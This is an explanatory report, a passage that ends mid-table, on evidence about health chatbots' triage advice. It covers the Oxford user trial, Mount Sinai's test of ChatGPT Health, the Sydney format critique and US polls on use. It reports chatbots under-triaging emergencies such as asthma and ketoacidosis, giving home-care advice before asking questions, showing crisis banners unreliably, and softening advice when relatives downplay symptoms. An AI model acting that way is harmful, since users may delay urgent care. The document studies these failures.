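To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but in the other nine the user never did.

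The Star reports this as user error in about half of the mistakes, which overstates the evidence. In 16 of the 30 sampled cases, the user's first message was incomplete, but some of these users later added the missing information. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. It is also normal for people to leave out information when they first talk to a doctor.

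One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The participant left out where the pain was and how often it came, both of which point toward gallstones, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Those details were on the participant's screen, but the participant evidently did not know that they mattered. Someone with real gallstones would know where it hurts but might also not know that the location matters.

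In the most widely quoted example, two participants were given the brain haemorrhage scenario and used GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, with a doctor's visit if the symptoms persisted. The other described the worst headache ever, with sudden onset, a stiff neck and an inability to stand light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room or call for help. Bean told the newspaper that very small differences in wording make very big differences.

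The messages differ in a medically important way, since a sudden onset is a warning sign of a haemorrhage. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that doctors learn which questions to ask when they haven't been given all the information. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. Its mild reply is also hard to defend on the information it had. The person sent to a dark room had reported a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o's other reply named meningitis as a possible cause of those symptoms.

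Other conversations went wrong even though the user had done nothing unusual. In two, the chatbot gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two more, it focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One chatbot recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a British participant in the same conversation.

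Users' own habits also mattered. Several mostly asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got replies about stress. Two attributed their choice to the chatbot's manner, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Some users recovered from early mistakes. For example, a participant with the kidney stone scenario steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached the right conclusion.

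It takes effort to give a chatbot the right facts and judge its reply, though a smooth conversation can hide this. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) calls these demands metacognitive because people have to monitor and direct their own thinking. They have to decide what they want to know, put it into words, notice when an answer doesn't fit and judge when to check it. The researchers had 15 people think aloud while using a GPT-4o chatbot on common problems such as migraine and insomnia. They cite earlier research in which people struggled to phrase their requests and often could not tell whether a request had worked. They also note that a chatbot's single, blended answer spares users the work of choosing between sources. That may have been a disadvantage in the Oxford trial, since people who compare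 several web pages get some practice at judging which one describes their case.

### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers rarely test chatbots on hundreds of members of the public before release. Instead, they use exam questions or a second language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their own results.

The exam test used 236 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. All of them mentioned conditions from the study's scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% passing mark. Their exam scores were higher than real users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and for choosing care in 26 of 30. The exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios users would find hard. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users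 scored below 20%.

For the simulation, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, received a scenario and consulted one of the three models before answering the same questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real participants. Their answers also varied far less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients were right about the level of care or all ten were wrong. Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly easier for real people when choosing care, and no easier when naming a condition.

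A language model playing a patient presumably reports the relevant symptoms more reliably than a person does, and many real conversations failed at that step. This is a reason for caution about any study that tested a chatbot only on simulated patients. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such tools with real users before companies or health services offer them to the public. Their results support that recommendation better than they support any particular estimate of harm.

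### Objections about the cases and the control group

Participants asked about illnesses they did not have. According to The Star, Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, said that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health. Bean and colleagues accept this and suggest moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed with written cases.

It is unclear which way the invented cases bias the results. They could make chatbots look worse than they are, because a person in pain has more reason to persist than someone earning £2.25, and can answer follow-up questions about details the scenarios leave out. They could also make chatbots look better, because the symptoms had already been put into clear words, as in any vignette. The comparison between groups is safer than the absolute scores, because all four groups had the same limitations.

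The control group could use anything, including what its members already knew, so the trial measures the effect of telling people to use a chatbot instead of leaving them to their usual methods. It does not strictly compare chatbots with search engines, and it can't show whether either is better than no help, because nobody had to answer unaided.

Bean and colleagues asked participants what they had relied on. Most of the control group had used a search engine or gone straight to a trusted website, and comments indicated that many searches ended at National Health Service pages. Machine-written summaries were still uncommon in search results at the time. People in countries without a free, well-written national health website might gain more from a chatbot. Chatbot users chose care about as well as the control group. If Levine and Mehrotra's finding that searching does not improve triage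 still holds, they also did no better than they would have unaided.

The conditions were also common, and Bean and colleagues say that results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms. People can draw on experience with a cold or hay fever. A chatbot's knowledge might help them more with an illness they have never heard of, though they would be even less able to judge its suggestions.

### Newer models

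Companies most often object that the models tested are out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star's source that the company had since withdrawn the version used in the trial and that its current models answered health questions significantly better. According to company data, they were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it unclear whether users would benefit. One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. The trial's results support Bean and colleagues' more cautious view. The models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could add very little. Any real improvement would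 have to come from getting the facts from users, presenting fewer and clearer suggestions, or judging urgency better. More follow-up questions would help to get the facts if users read and answer them.

A small test from the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how current chatbots open a conversation. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague, misspelled and harmless-sounding message and become more worrying with each turn. They sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chosen to resemble the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When the models had no special instructions, nine of the 12 first replies gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, often alongside the advice.

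In one case, the patient writes about vomiting and blames food poisoning. The patient later mentions insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped injection and abnormal breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. In another case, a person with a sore leg suspects a pulled muscle, and all three models suggested treatment for muscle strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot. The replies were better when the patient opened with "chest hurt", as all three models began with warning signs and asked questions. The models seem to be more careful when the wording is alarming, which is little help to people who don't realise that their symptoms are serious.

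Hua and colleagues point out that early advice is not unsafe in itself, and the models corrected the patient's risky plans, such as sleeping it off, in eight of nine instances once the patient had stated them. The test was also very small. The team picked four cases to illustrate a problem and ran each once per model, with a scripted patient. The results show that newer chatbots still often give advice before asking questions, but not how many people would stop reading before reaching those questions.

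Larger studies of newer systems have not yet tested how chatbots affect people's decisions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot, but assessed the accuracy of the possible diagnoses, not what people decided. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on the public Symptomate website in 2025 and records what care people said they would seek. Users chose between a fixed questionnaire and a conversational version built on a language model, so any difference between the two may reflect who chose which.

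The trial that comes closest to settling how chatbots compare with web search took place in China between April and July 2025. Its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists it as completed and says that a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan recruited 6,360 adults through an online survey platform. The design closely follows Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, with 48 short cases and participants answering before and after consulting a tool, but the researchers randomly assigned participants to either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine such as Baidu or Bing. They also gave the cases to 33 experienced general physicians and to four models working alone.

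This design would fill several gaps by comparing a chatbot with search alone, recording each person's answer before and after, and using a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, alongside the more conventional DeepSeek-V3. If the team split the participants evenly, the trial could detect a difference of about three percentage points. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists two main outcomes: the share of people who included the correct diagnosis among up to three possible causes, and the share who chose exactly the right level of care. The second is stricter than the 2021 experiment's measure, which merged the levels of care into two and which the Chinese team kept only as a secondary outcome.

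No results had appeared by early December 2026, more than a year after the trial ended. The team submitted the registration in November 2025, more than four months after the last participant had finished, so it can't show which outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. They also excluded people who finished in under six minutes in the chatbot group, but in under three in the search group. Someone who spent four minutes on the task would therefore count in the search group but not in the chatbot group. If hurried participants make worse decisions, this rule alone would make the chatbot look better.

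## The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health and the dispute over its method

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT, where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask about their own results. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and says that physicians helped shape how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health, though at first only a small group from a waiting list could use the new space.

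Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing how well it judged urgency. In February, they made headlines with their finding that it had rated about half of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Researchers in Sydney then gave the same cases to other models and concluded that the test's design accounted for much of that figure. Both teams typed in the cases themselves, so neither test involved lay users.

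### Sixty vignettes and four letters

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios from 21 clinical areas, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made care hard to get. ChatGPT Health answered each variant in a new conversation, which gave 960 responses.

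The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, and choose one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

Three physicians set the reference answers using professional guidelines. They agreed closely (kappa 0.90), but all three co-wrote the paper. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The table covers the other half, which had a single right answer.

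| Reference answer | Scenarios | Right, all responses | Right, with test results | Right, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35% | 66% | 5% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 93% | 97% | 89% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 86% | 68% |
| Emergency room now | 2 | 48% | 44% | 53% |

The last column, where ChatGPT Health had only symptoms to go on, is closest to the position of someone at home. Staying at home was the right answer for 64 of these responses, and ChatGPT Health recommended it in 3. Kopka and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.2 almost never advised self-care. The four scenarios were a sore throat, harmless extra heartbeats, blood in the urine after exercise and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. Some of the caution is hard to call a mistake, because many doctors would probably also tell the person with rectal bleeding to see a doctor,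 as ChatGPT Health did in 31 of 32 responses.

ChatGPT Health also had to rate its confidence. The ratings averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, so they would not have helped a user spot a mistake.

### The 52% figure

The 52% error rate is 33 of 64 responses. All 64 concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of someone short of insulin. Of the 33 errors, 28 were about asthma. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

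The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide slightly raised, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret as a sign that breathing was about to fail. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned that the patient needed prompt attention but repeatedly noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

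ChatGPT Health made fewer errors on ketoacidosis, but they are harder to defend. Some of its explanations correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis and still advised waiting a day or two, although the guidelines treat even a mild case as an emergency. All five errors occurred when the case included laboratory results, which prove the diagnosis. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room all 16 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that normal values among the laboratory results were falsely reassuring, but five errors are too few to establish that.

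One of the journal's reviewers questioned whether four emergency vignettes could support the main claim. In reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency room. Adding them to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The team ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model, and reported them separately.

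Neither percentage estimates how often a real emergency would get the wrong advice, because the cases were not a representative sample of the emergencies people bring to chatbots. The contrast between the two groups is more informative, as ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with classic symptoms but did much worse when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble came in cases with an "element of time".

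The same reviewer was still not convinced that the 960 responses were 960 independent tests. Most of the variants hardly changed the answers, so the 64 emergency responses are closer to four questions asked 16 times each.

### Relatives who play symptoms down

Only one of the four details had a statistically significant effect on the advice. When friends or relatives had played the symptoms down, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its answer to the unaltered case in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without such a remark. That is a fourfold rise in the raw counts. The published odds ratio, 11.7, comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

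This effect appeared only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers, and only 3 of those 480 responses recommended less urgent care than either answer. The paper says the majority of the shifts were toward less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40. In vignettes with one clearly right answer, such remarks didn't significantly increase under-triage.

The patient's race had no statistically significant effect either, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a serious one. The odds of under-triage for Black patients were 1.96 times those for white patients, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53.

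### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a "Help is available" banner with the number of a US crisis line when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. In one vignette, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none when the patient also supplied normal lab results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested seven suicidal patients, each with and without test results. The banner appeared in 4 of the 14 vignettes and in 41 of the 224 responses. They describe the pattern as inverted because the banner appeared more often for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did. Their counts support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients with a method in mind and 25 of 128 (20%) to the others, and nearly all of these banners came from one patient in each group. They also told the reviewers that they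 found no systematic relationship with severity. The test did show that the banner was missing from about four-fifths of the responses and that a user could not have predicted when it would appear.

They counted banners, so a response without one may still have urged the person to get help. In the main test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of 64 responses to psychiatric cases with a single right answer. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* scored the advice itself and found under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). In those 23 trials, the chatbots' explanations often described severe deterioration but cited the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason for less urgent care.

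### The same vignettes in four formats

The challenge from Sydney came from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They objected that Ramaswamy and colleagues had set ChatGPT Health an exam, with a forced choice and a ban on questions, when people use it for conversation. To measure how much this mattered, they took the 60 original vignettes in their plainest variant, without remarks from relatives or barriers to care. They put them to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats:

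- the original prompt, word for word;
- the original wording without the answer instructions, so that the model could reply freely;
- a patient-style message with the same facts in ordinary prose, also answered freely;
- the same patient-style message with an instruction to reply with one letter.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
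| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free reply | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style message, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The patient-style messages with free replies, which look most like ordinary use, scored slightly worse overall than the original prompt and much worse on emergencies. If the objection were right and requiring a letter answer had caused the original failures, removing that requirement should have reduced them.

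Part of the rise comes from the scoring. Two language models converted each free reply into a letter and were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. Every free reply that counted as under-triage in the patient-style emergencies got a C, which means "within 24–48 hours", but the advice was more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the tested models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges had to choose a letter that was either not urgent enough or too urgent.

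When the same patient-style message required a single-letter answer, the answer was D in all 12 responses to that case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this difference comes from the scoring and how much from the models giving different advice. Both judges were also among the six models tested, and they disagreed with each other on 11.5% of the free replies.

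The six models scored 81.8% on the original prompt, slightly above ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same 60 vignettes, and they did better only on the emergencies. For the fairest comparison on those, Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies, or 25%, when each was given in its plainest variant. But when asthma was described by symptoms alone, it chose the emergency room in just one of the 16 variants, which happened to be the plainest. The 25% is therefore partly luck, and the 52% better describes how ChatGPT Health handled those four vignettes.

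The format also cannot explain why ChatGPT Health missed 52% when six other models given the same prompt missed 17%. The remaining explanations are chance, the extra variants and differences between the models. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini, a small model. The Sydney team could not test the product because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, so the team used the companies' models directly.

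### The asthma case

In a smaller, earlier study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on an asthma attack and varied only how the model had to answer. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
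| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly recommended emergency care every time they could answer in their own words, but mostly chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a letter.

The Sydney team wrote this asthma case itself, with the help of language models and under a physician's direction, instead of using the Mount Sinai one. On Mount Sinai's original asthma vignettes, the effect was reversed. With test results included, the newer models recommended the emergency room in all 12 responses to the original prompt, but in 7 or 8 of 12 free replies to the patient-style message, depending on the judge. With symptoms alone, the number recommending it fell from 4 of 12 to none.

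Even in the Sydney team's own case, both the wording and the requirement to answer with a letter affected the models' choices. When the researchers shortened the case to a patient-style message and still required a letter, all five models chose emergency care in every one of 25 attempts.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked for the cause inside three small open models. Internal signals associated with medical concepts were active while a model processed the case, whichever answer format it was given, but inactive when it produced a letter. In the smallest model, shuffling which letter stood for which option restored accuracy to the free-reply level, so the letters themselves had apparently biased its answers. Multiple choice helped the other two models. The much larger commercial models may work differently.

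The teams also disagree about the right answer for asthma. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the patient in one of the asthma scenarios to the emergency room, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The physician who checked the Sydney team's results thought that "emergency room now" was not the only defensible answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues have the stronger case when the patient's readings show low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. But their symptoms-only version kept the same reference answer without those readings, which makes the answer much easier to dispute.

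Without that version, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 18 of the remaining 48 responses to emergencies (38%). The newer models under-triaged in none of their 36 responses to the same three vignettes with the original prompt. They were tested only on the plainest variant, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the product OpenAI launched in January had a real weakness in recognising developing emergencies.

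The Sydney data also support the worry that relatives who play down symptoms can sway a chatbot's advice. In a side test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case with the original prompt. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a remark playing down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Such remarks can therefore affect some models' advice in clear emergencies as well as borderline cases, although eight attempts are very few.

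### From a single prompt to a real user

Fraile Navarro and colleagues first published only the smaller study and argued that the models performed better in natural conversation. They withdrew that general claim after running the original vignettes, but they still argue that a single reply is a poor measure of a tool built for conversation. By searching for key phrases, they counted 60% of the free replies to patient-style messages as making going to hospital conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% as asking the patient at least one question.

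A real user with ketoacidosis might therefore get a plan that leads to the right care, if they own a glucose meter, use it and act on the result. The physician on the Sydney team judged such replies safe. That seems reasonable for someone who has managed type 1 diabetes for years, but less so for someone who skims the reply and goes to bed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health would probably do no better in real use than in their test, because their vignettes were complete and well organised and patients' messages often aren't. The Sydney team answers that the chatbot can ask patients for what they left out. The Oxford trial partly supports both, because some participants supplied missing symptoms later in the conversation and others never did. Half of the Mount Sinai vignettes also include test results. A carbon dioxide reading like the asthma patient's normally comes from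 a blood test in a clinic or hospital, so a person who has one has usually reached care already.

OpenAI's objection was similar to the Sydney team's. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was still open to only a limited number of people while the company worked on safety. Before publication, reviewers had questioned the forced choice and suggested that the team let the model reply freely and then sort its answers into levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the lettered answers because these made scoring reproducible, but they acknowledged the limitation and reported that they had tried no other wording. They do not appear to have published a response to the Sydney study. Mount Sinai plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

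On 23 July, OpenAI opened the health features to all adult ChatGPT users in the United States. It also stopped requiring people to use a separate space for them, because more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside it. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI credits a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with "meaningful gains in recognizing when urgent care may be needed". The announcement gives no figures for those gains and does not mention the Mount Sinai study. The January results therefore apply to an earlier design and earlier models, and nobody outside the company has published a repeat of the test on the new version.

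In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the family physician Kenny Lin concludes from the Mount Sinai and Oxford studies that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients don't know is relevant. To test that ability, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, letting the chatbot ask its questions, and scoring only the final advice.

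## Visits, delays and self-treatment after asking a chatbot, 2025 to 2026

Evidence on what people do about their own symptoms after a chatbot has answered comes from opinion polls, a large set of logs from one symptom checker's website, interviews with patients and a few case reports, since written cases cannot show this. Most of the evidence depends on what people remember doing or say they intend to do.

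### How many people ask

KFF, a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026 (KFF, 2026). In the past year, 32% had asked an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health, with some asking about both. More had consulted a health professional (80%) or a search engine (68%). The 32% probably excludes many people who read an AI summary in their search results without looking for one.

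Other pollsters got quite different figures. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (West Health, 2026) reports a survey of 5,660 adults that the foundation West Health and the pollster Gallup ran in late 2025. KFF also ran a second poll in May. The table shows each poll's definition of use.

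| Poll | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| West Health and Gallup, October–December 2025 | In the past 30 days | about 25% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | In the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | At least once a month | 29% |
| KFF, May 2026 | Any answer except "never" | 59% |
| Pew, June 2026 | "Ever", for at least one of eight reasons | 34% |

KFF's two polls were about ten weeks apart, so the difference between 32% and 59% is very unlikely to reflect a real change. In May, KFF asked how often people used AI tools or chatbots for health information, and 31% chose "occasionally". That answer has no time limit, so someone who tried a chatbot once two years ago could choose it. People may also have been less likely to choose "never" because most of the other options meant "yes".

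The Pew Research Center (2026) first asked people whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and put its health questions only to the 51% who said yes. KFF found more people using AI for health than Pew found using chatbots for anything. Some of KFF's respondents may have been thinking of the AI summaries in their search results, which people would be less likely to call a chatbot.

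Estimates of chatbot use also depend on how often someone must use one to be counted. The headline of EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* is based on an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, in which 7% of respondents said they used chatbots for health information often or extremely often. In the same survey, 59% said they never did, so about 41% did at least occasionally.

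In KFF's surveys, the share of people using AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% two years later, while the share who never did fell from 63% to 41%. An earlier survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about a quarter of adults had used AI for health information. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reported the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users.

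Many of these people want a lab result explained or two treatments compared, and never ask a chatbot whether they need care. The polls worded their questions about self-triage differently but found similar rates. In KFF's poll, 16% of adults said they had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, and in Pew's, 15% said they ever do. Either share is about 40 million people in the United States. Around a quarter of adults in each poll had used a chatbot to look into symptoms.

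### Who asks, and why

People who use chatbots for health are younger and better off than average. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 used them for this purpose, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. The share was 48% among people with upper incomes and 28% among those with lower incomes. College graduates were almost twice as likely to use chatbots for health as people who had not gone beyond high school.

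Among people in KFF's first poll who had used AI for health, the most common major reason was wanting quick information or support (65%). Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable looking things up privately (36%), cost (19%), and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18%).

Those last two reasons are much more common among some users than others. Among users under 30, 38% cited having no provider or appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited the cost of seeing a provider. West Health used a lower income threshold and found a steeper gradient. Of recent users earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.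 Poorer people are less likely to ask a chatbot at all, but those who do are more likely to ask because they can't afford a doctor.

The fair comparison depends on what advice a person would otherwise have had. Someone with a family doctor and good insurance may lose something by relying on a chatbot, but even an imperfect answer might help someone who would otherwise have had no advice. The UK participants in the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues could have got advice without a chatbot.

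In the Pew survey, 26% of people who used chatbots for health were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information. Participants in the Oxford trial left out details unintentionally, but a real patient may deliberately leave out something like a pregnancy or a psychiatric drug and get advice that doesn't fit their situation.

### Seeing a clinician afterwards

In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they had later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The other 42% amount to about 12% of all US adults, since 29% of adults had used AI for physical health (0.42 × 29%). Among people who had asked about mental health, 42% said they had followed up with a mental health professional.

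Young adults were the least likely to see a doctor after asking AI. KFF reports that 21% of all adults aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about a physical problem and not seen a doctor about it afterwards. Since 36% of that age group had asked, about 58% of those who asked (21 ÷ 36) did not see a doctor, though this estimate is rough because they are a small group.

These figures are weak evidence of missed care. Someone who asked what a cholesterol reading meant or how long a cold lasts had no particular need to see a doctor. KFF also had no comparison group, so its figures can't show whether people who used a search engine, or asked nobody, would have seen a doctor more often. And because the question was a single yes-or-no covering a whole year, someone who asked a chatbot about ten problems and saw a doctor about one could answer yes. When KFF asked people who got health advice from social media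 how often they checked it with a professional, 67% said at least some of the time, but only 36% said most or every time.

In a West Health and Gallup survey, 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its information or advice had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen, while 84% still saw one. West Health equates the 14% to roughly 14 million adults, but 14% of the just over 66 million users it reports is about 9 million. It doesn't explain the difference, so the percentage is safer to quote than the total.

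Even the 14% rests on people's guesses about what they would have done, and it mixes good and bad decisions. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary, but others may have concerned the first sign of something serious. In an Associated Press story published by PBS News (2026), a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor. Most side effects of these drugs are unpleasant but harmless, but a few are emergencies, and poll responses don't show which kind a respondent had.

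West Health's announcement gives no matching figure for visits that AI prompted. The older worry about web search was that it led people to make extra appointments. White and Horvitz asked their Microsoft colleagues about this, and 24% said it had. Without figures for both skipped and extra visits in the same group of people, it is impossible to say whether chatbots raise or lower demand for care overall.

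### Following the advice and checking it

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people to compare what they do with advice from different online sources. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the participants, 98% had used search engines for health information and 21.2% had used chatbots.

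Of the chatbot users, 48.4% had followed the advice and 19.4% had cross-checked it, both lower shares than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as more cautious about following advice, which seems fair, but a cautious person would also be expected to look for a second source. Perhaps people dismissed answers they doubted without checking them, or perhaps an answer that sounds like a summary of many sources gives people less reason to look for another one.

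With only 63 chatbot users, such explanations are guesswork. The percentages correspond to 30 and 12 people out of 62, so one person's answer was presumably missing. The true share who follow a chatbot's advice could be from about 36% to 61%, and the share who check it from about 11% to 31%. The participants do online surveys for money, so they are probably more at ease with computers than most patients. Following advice could also mean anything from drinking more water to stopping a medicine. The survey is a useful early sign that people didn't simply obey chatbots, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

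### Two versions of one symptom checker

The largest dataset on behaviour comes from Symptomate, a free online symptom checker. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, by researchers from Infermedica, which makes the tool, covers 116,890 sessions completed between January and August 2025. Users who opened the page in English could choose the usual questionnaire ("start interview") or a conversation ("try chatbot").

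Both versions used the same Bayesian engine, with a library of more than 900 diseases and 1,800 symptoms. In the chat version, a language model read what people typed, matched it to standard medical terms and rephrased the engine's questions in ordinary language. The engine chose which level of care to recommend. The study therefore tests a new way of asking and answering, not the advice a general chatbot such as ChatGPT would have written itself. Reading free text also introduced errors. In Infermedica's preliminary internal tests on 2,500 messages, 73% of the medical terms the program picked out were right.

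Most people (86%) chose the questionnaire. More than half of the questionnaire's users were aged 18 to 29 and 71% were female, compared with 41% and 64% for the chat. Chat sessions lasted a median of 8 minutes 21 seconds, almost twice as long as the questionnaire, although 88 seconds of the difference came from waiting for the program's replies. The chat collected a median of 36 symptoms and risk factors, compared with 32 for the questionnaire. It also recorded a history of stress in 13.3% of sessions, compared with 1% for the questionnaire, but only the chat asked an open question about recent changes in people's lives.

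After the advice, people could say what care they intended to seek, and the table covers those who answered. The percentages of people given each kind of advice come from the published counts, which the researchers weighted to match the chat users to the questionnaire users in age and sex.

| Advice | Questionnaire: given this advice | Questionnaire: planned to follow it | Chat: given this advice | Chat: planned to follow it |
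|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 8.8% | 61.9% | 12.2% | 85.4% |
| See a doctor, routine | 36.5% | 32.3% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
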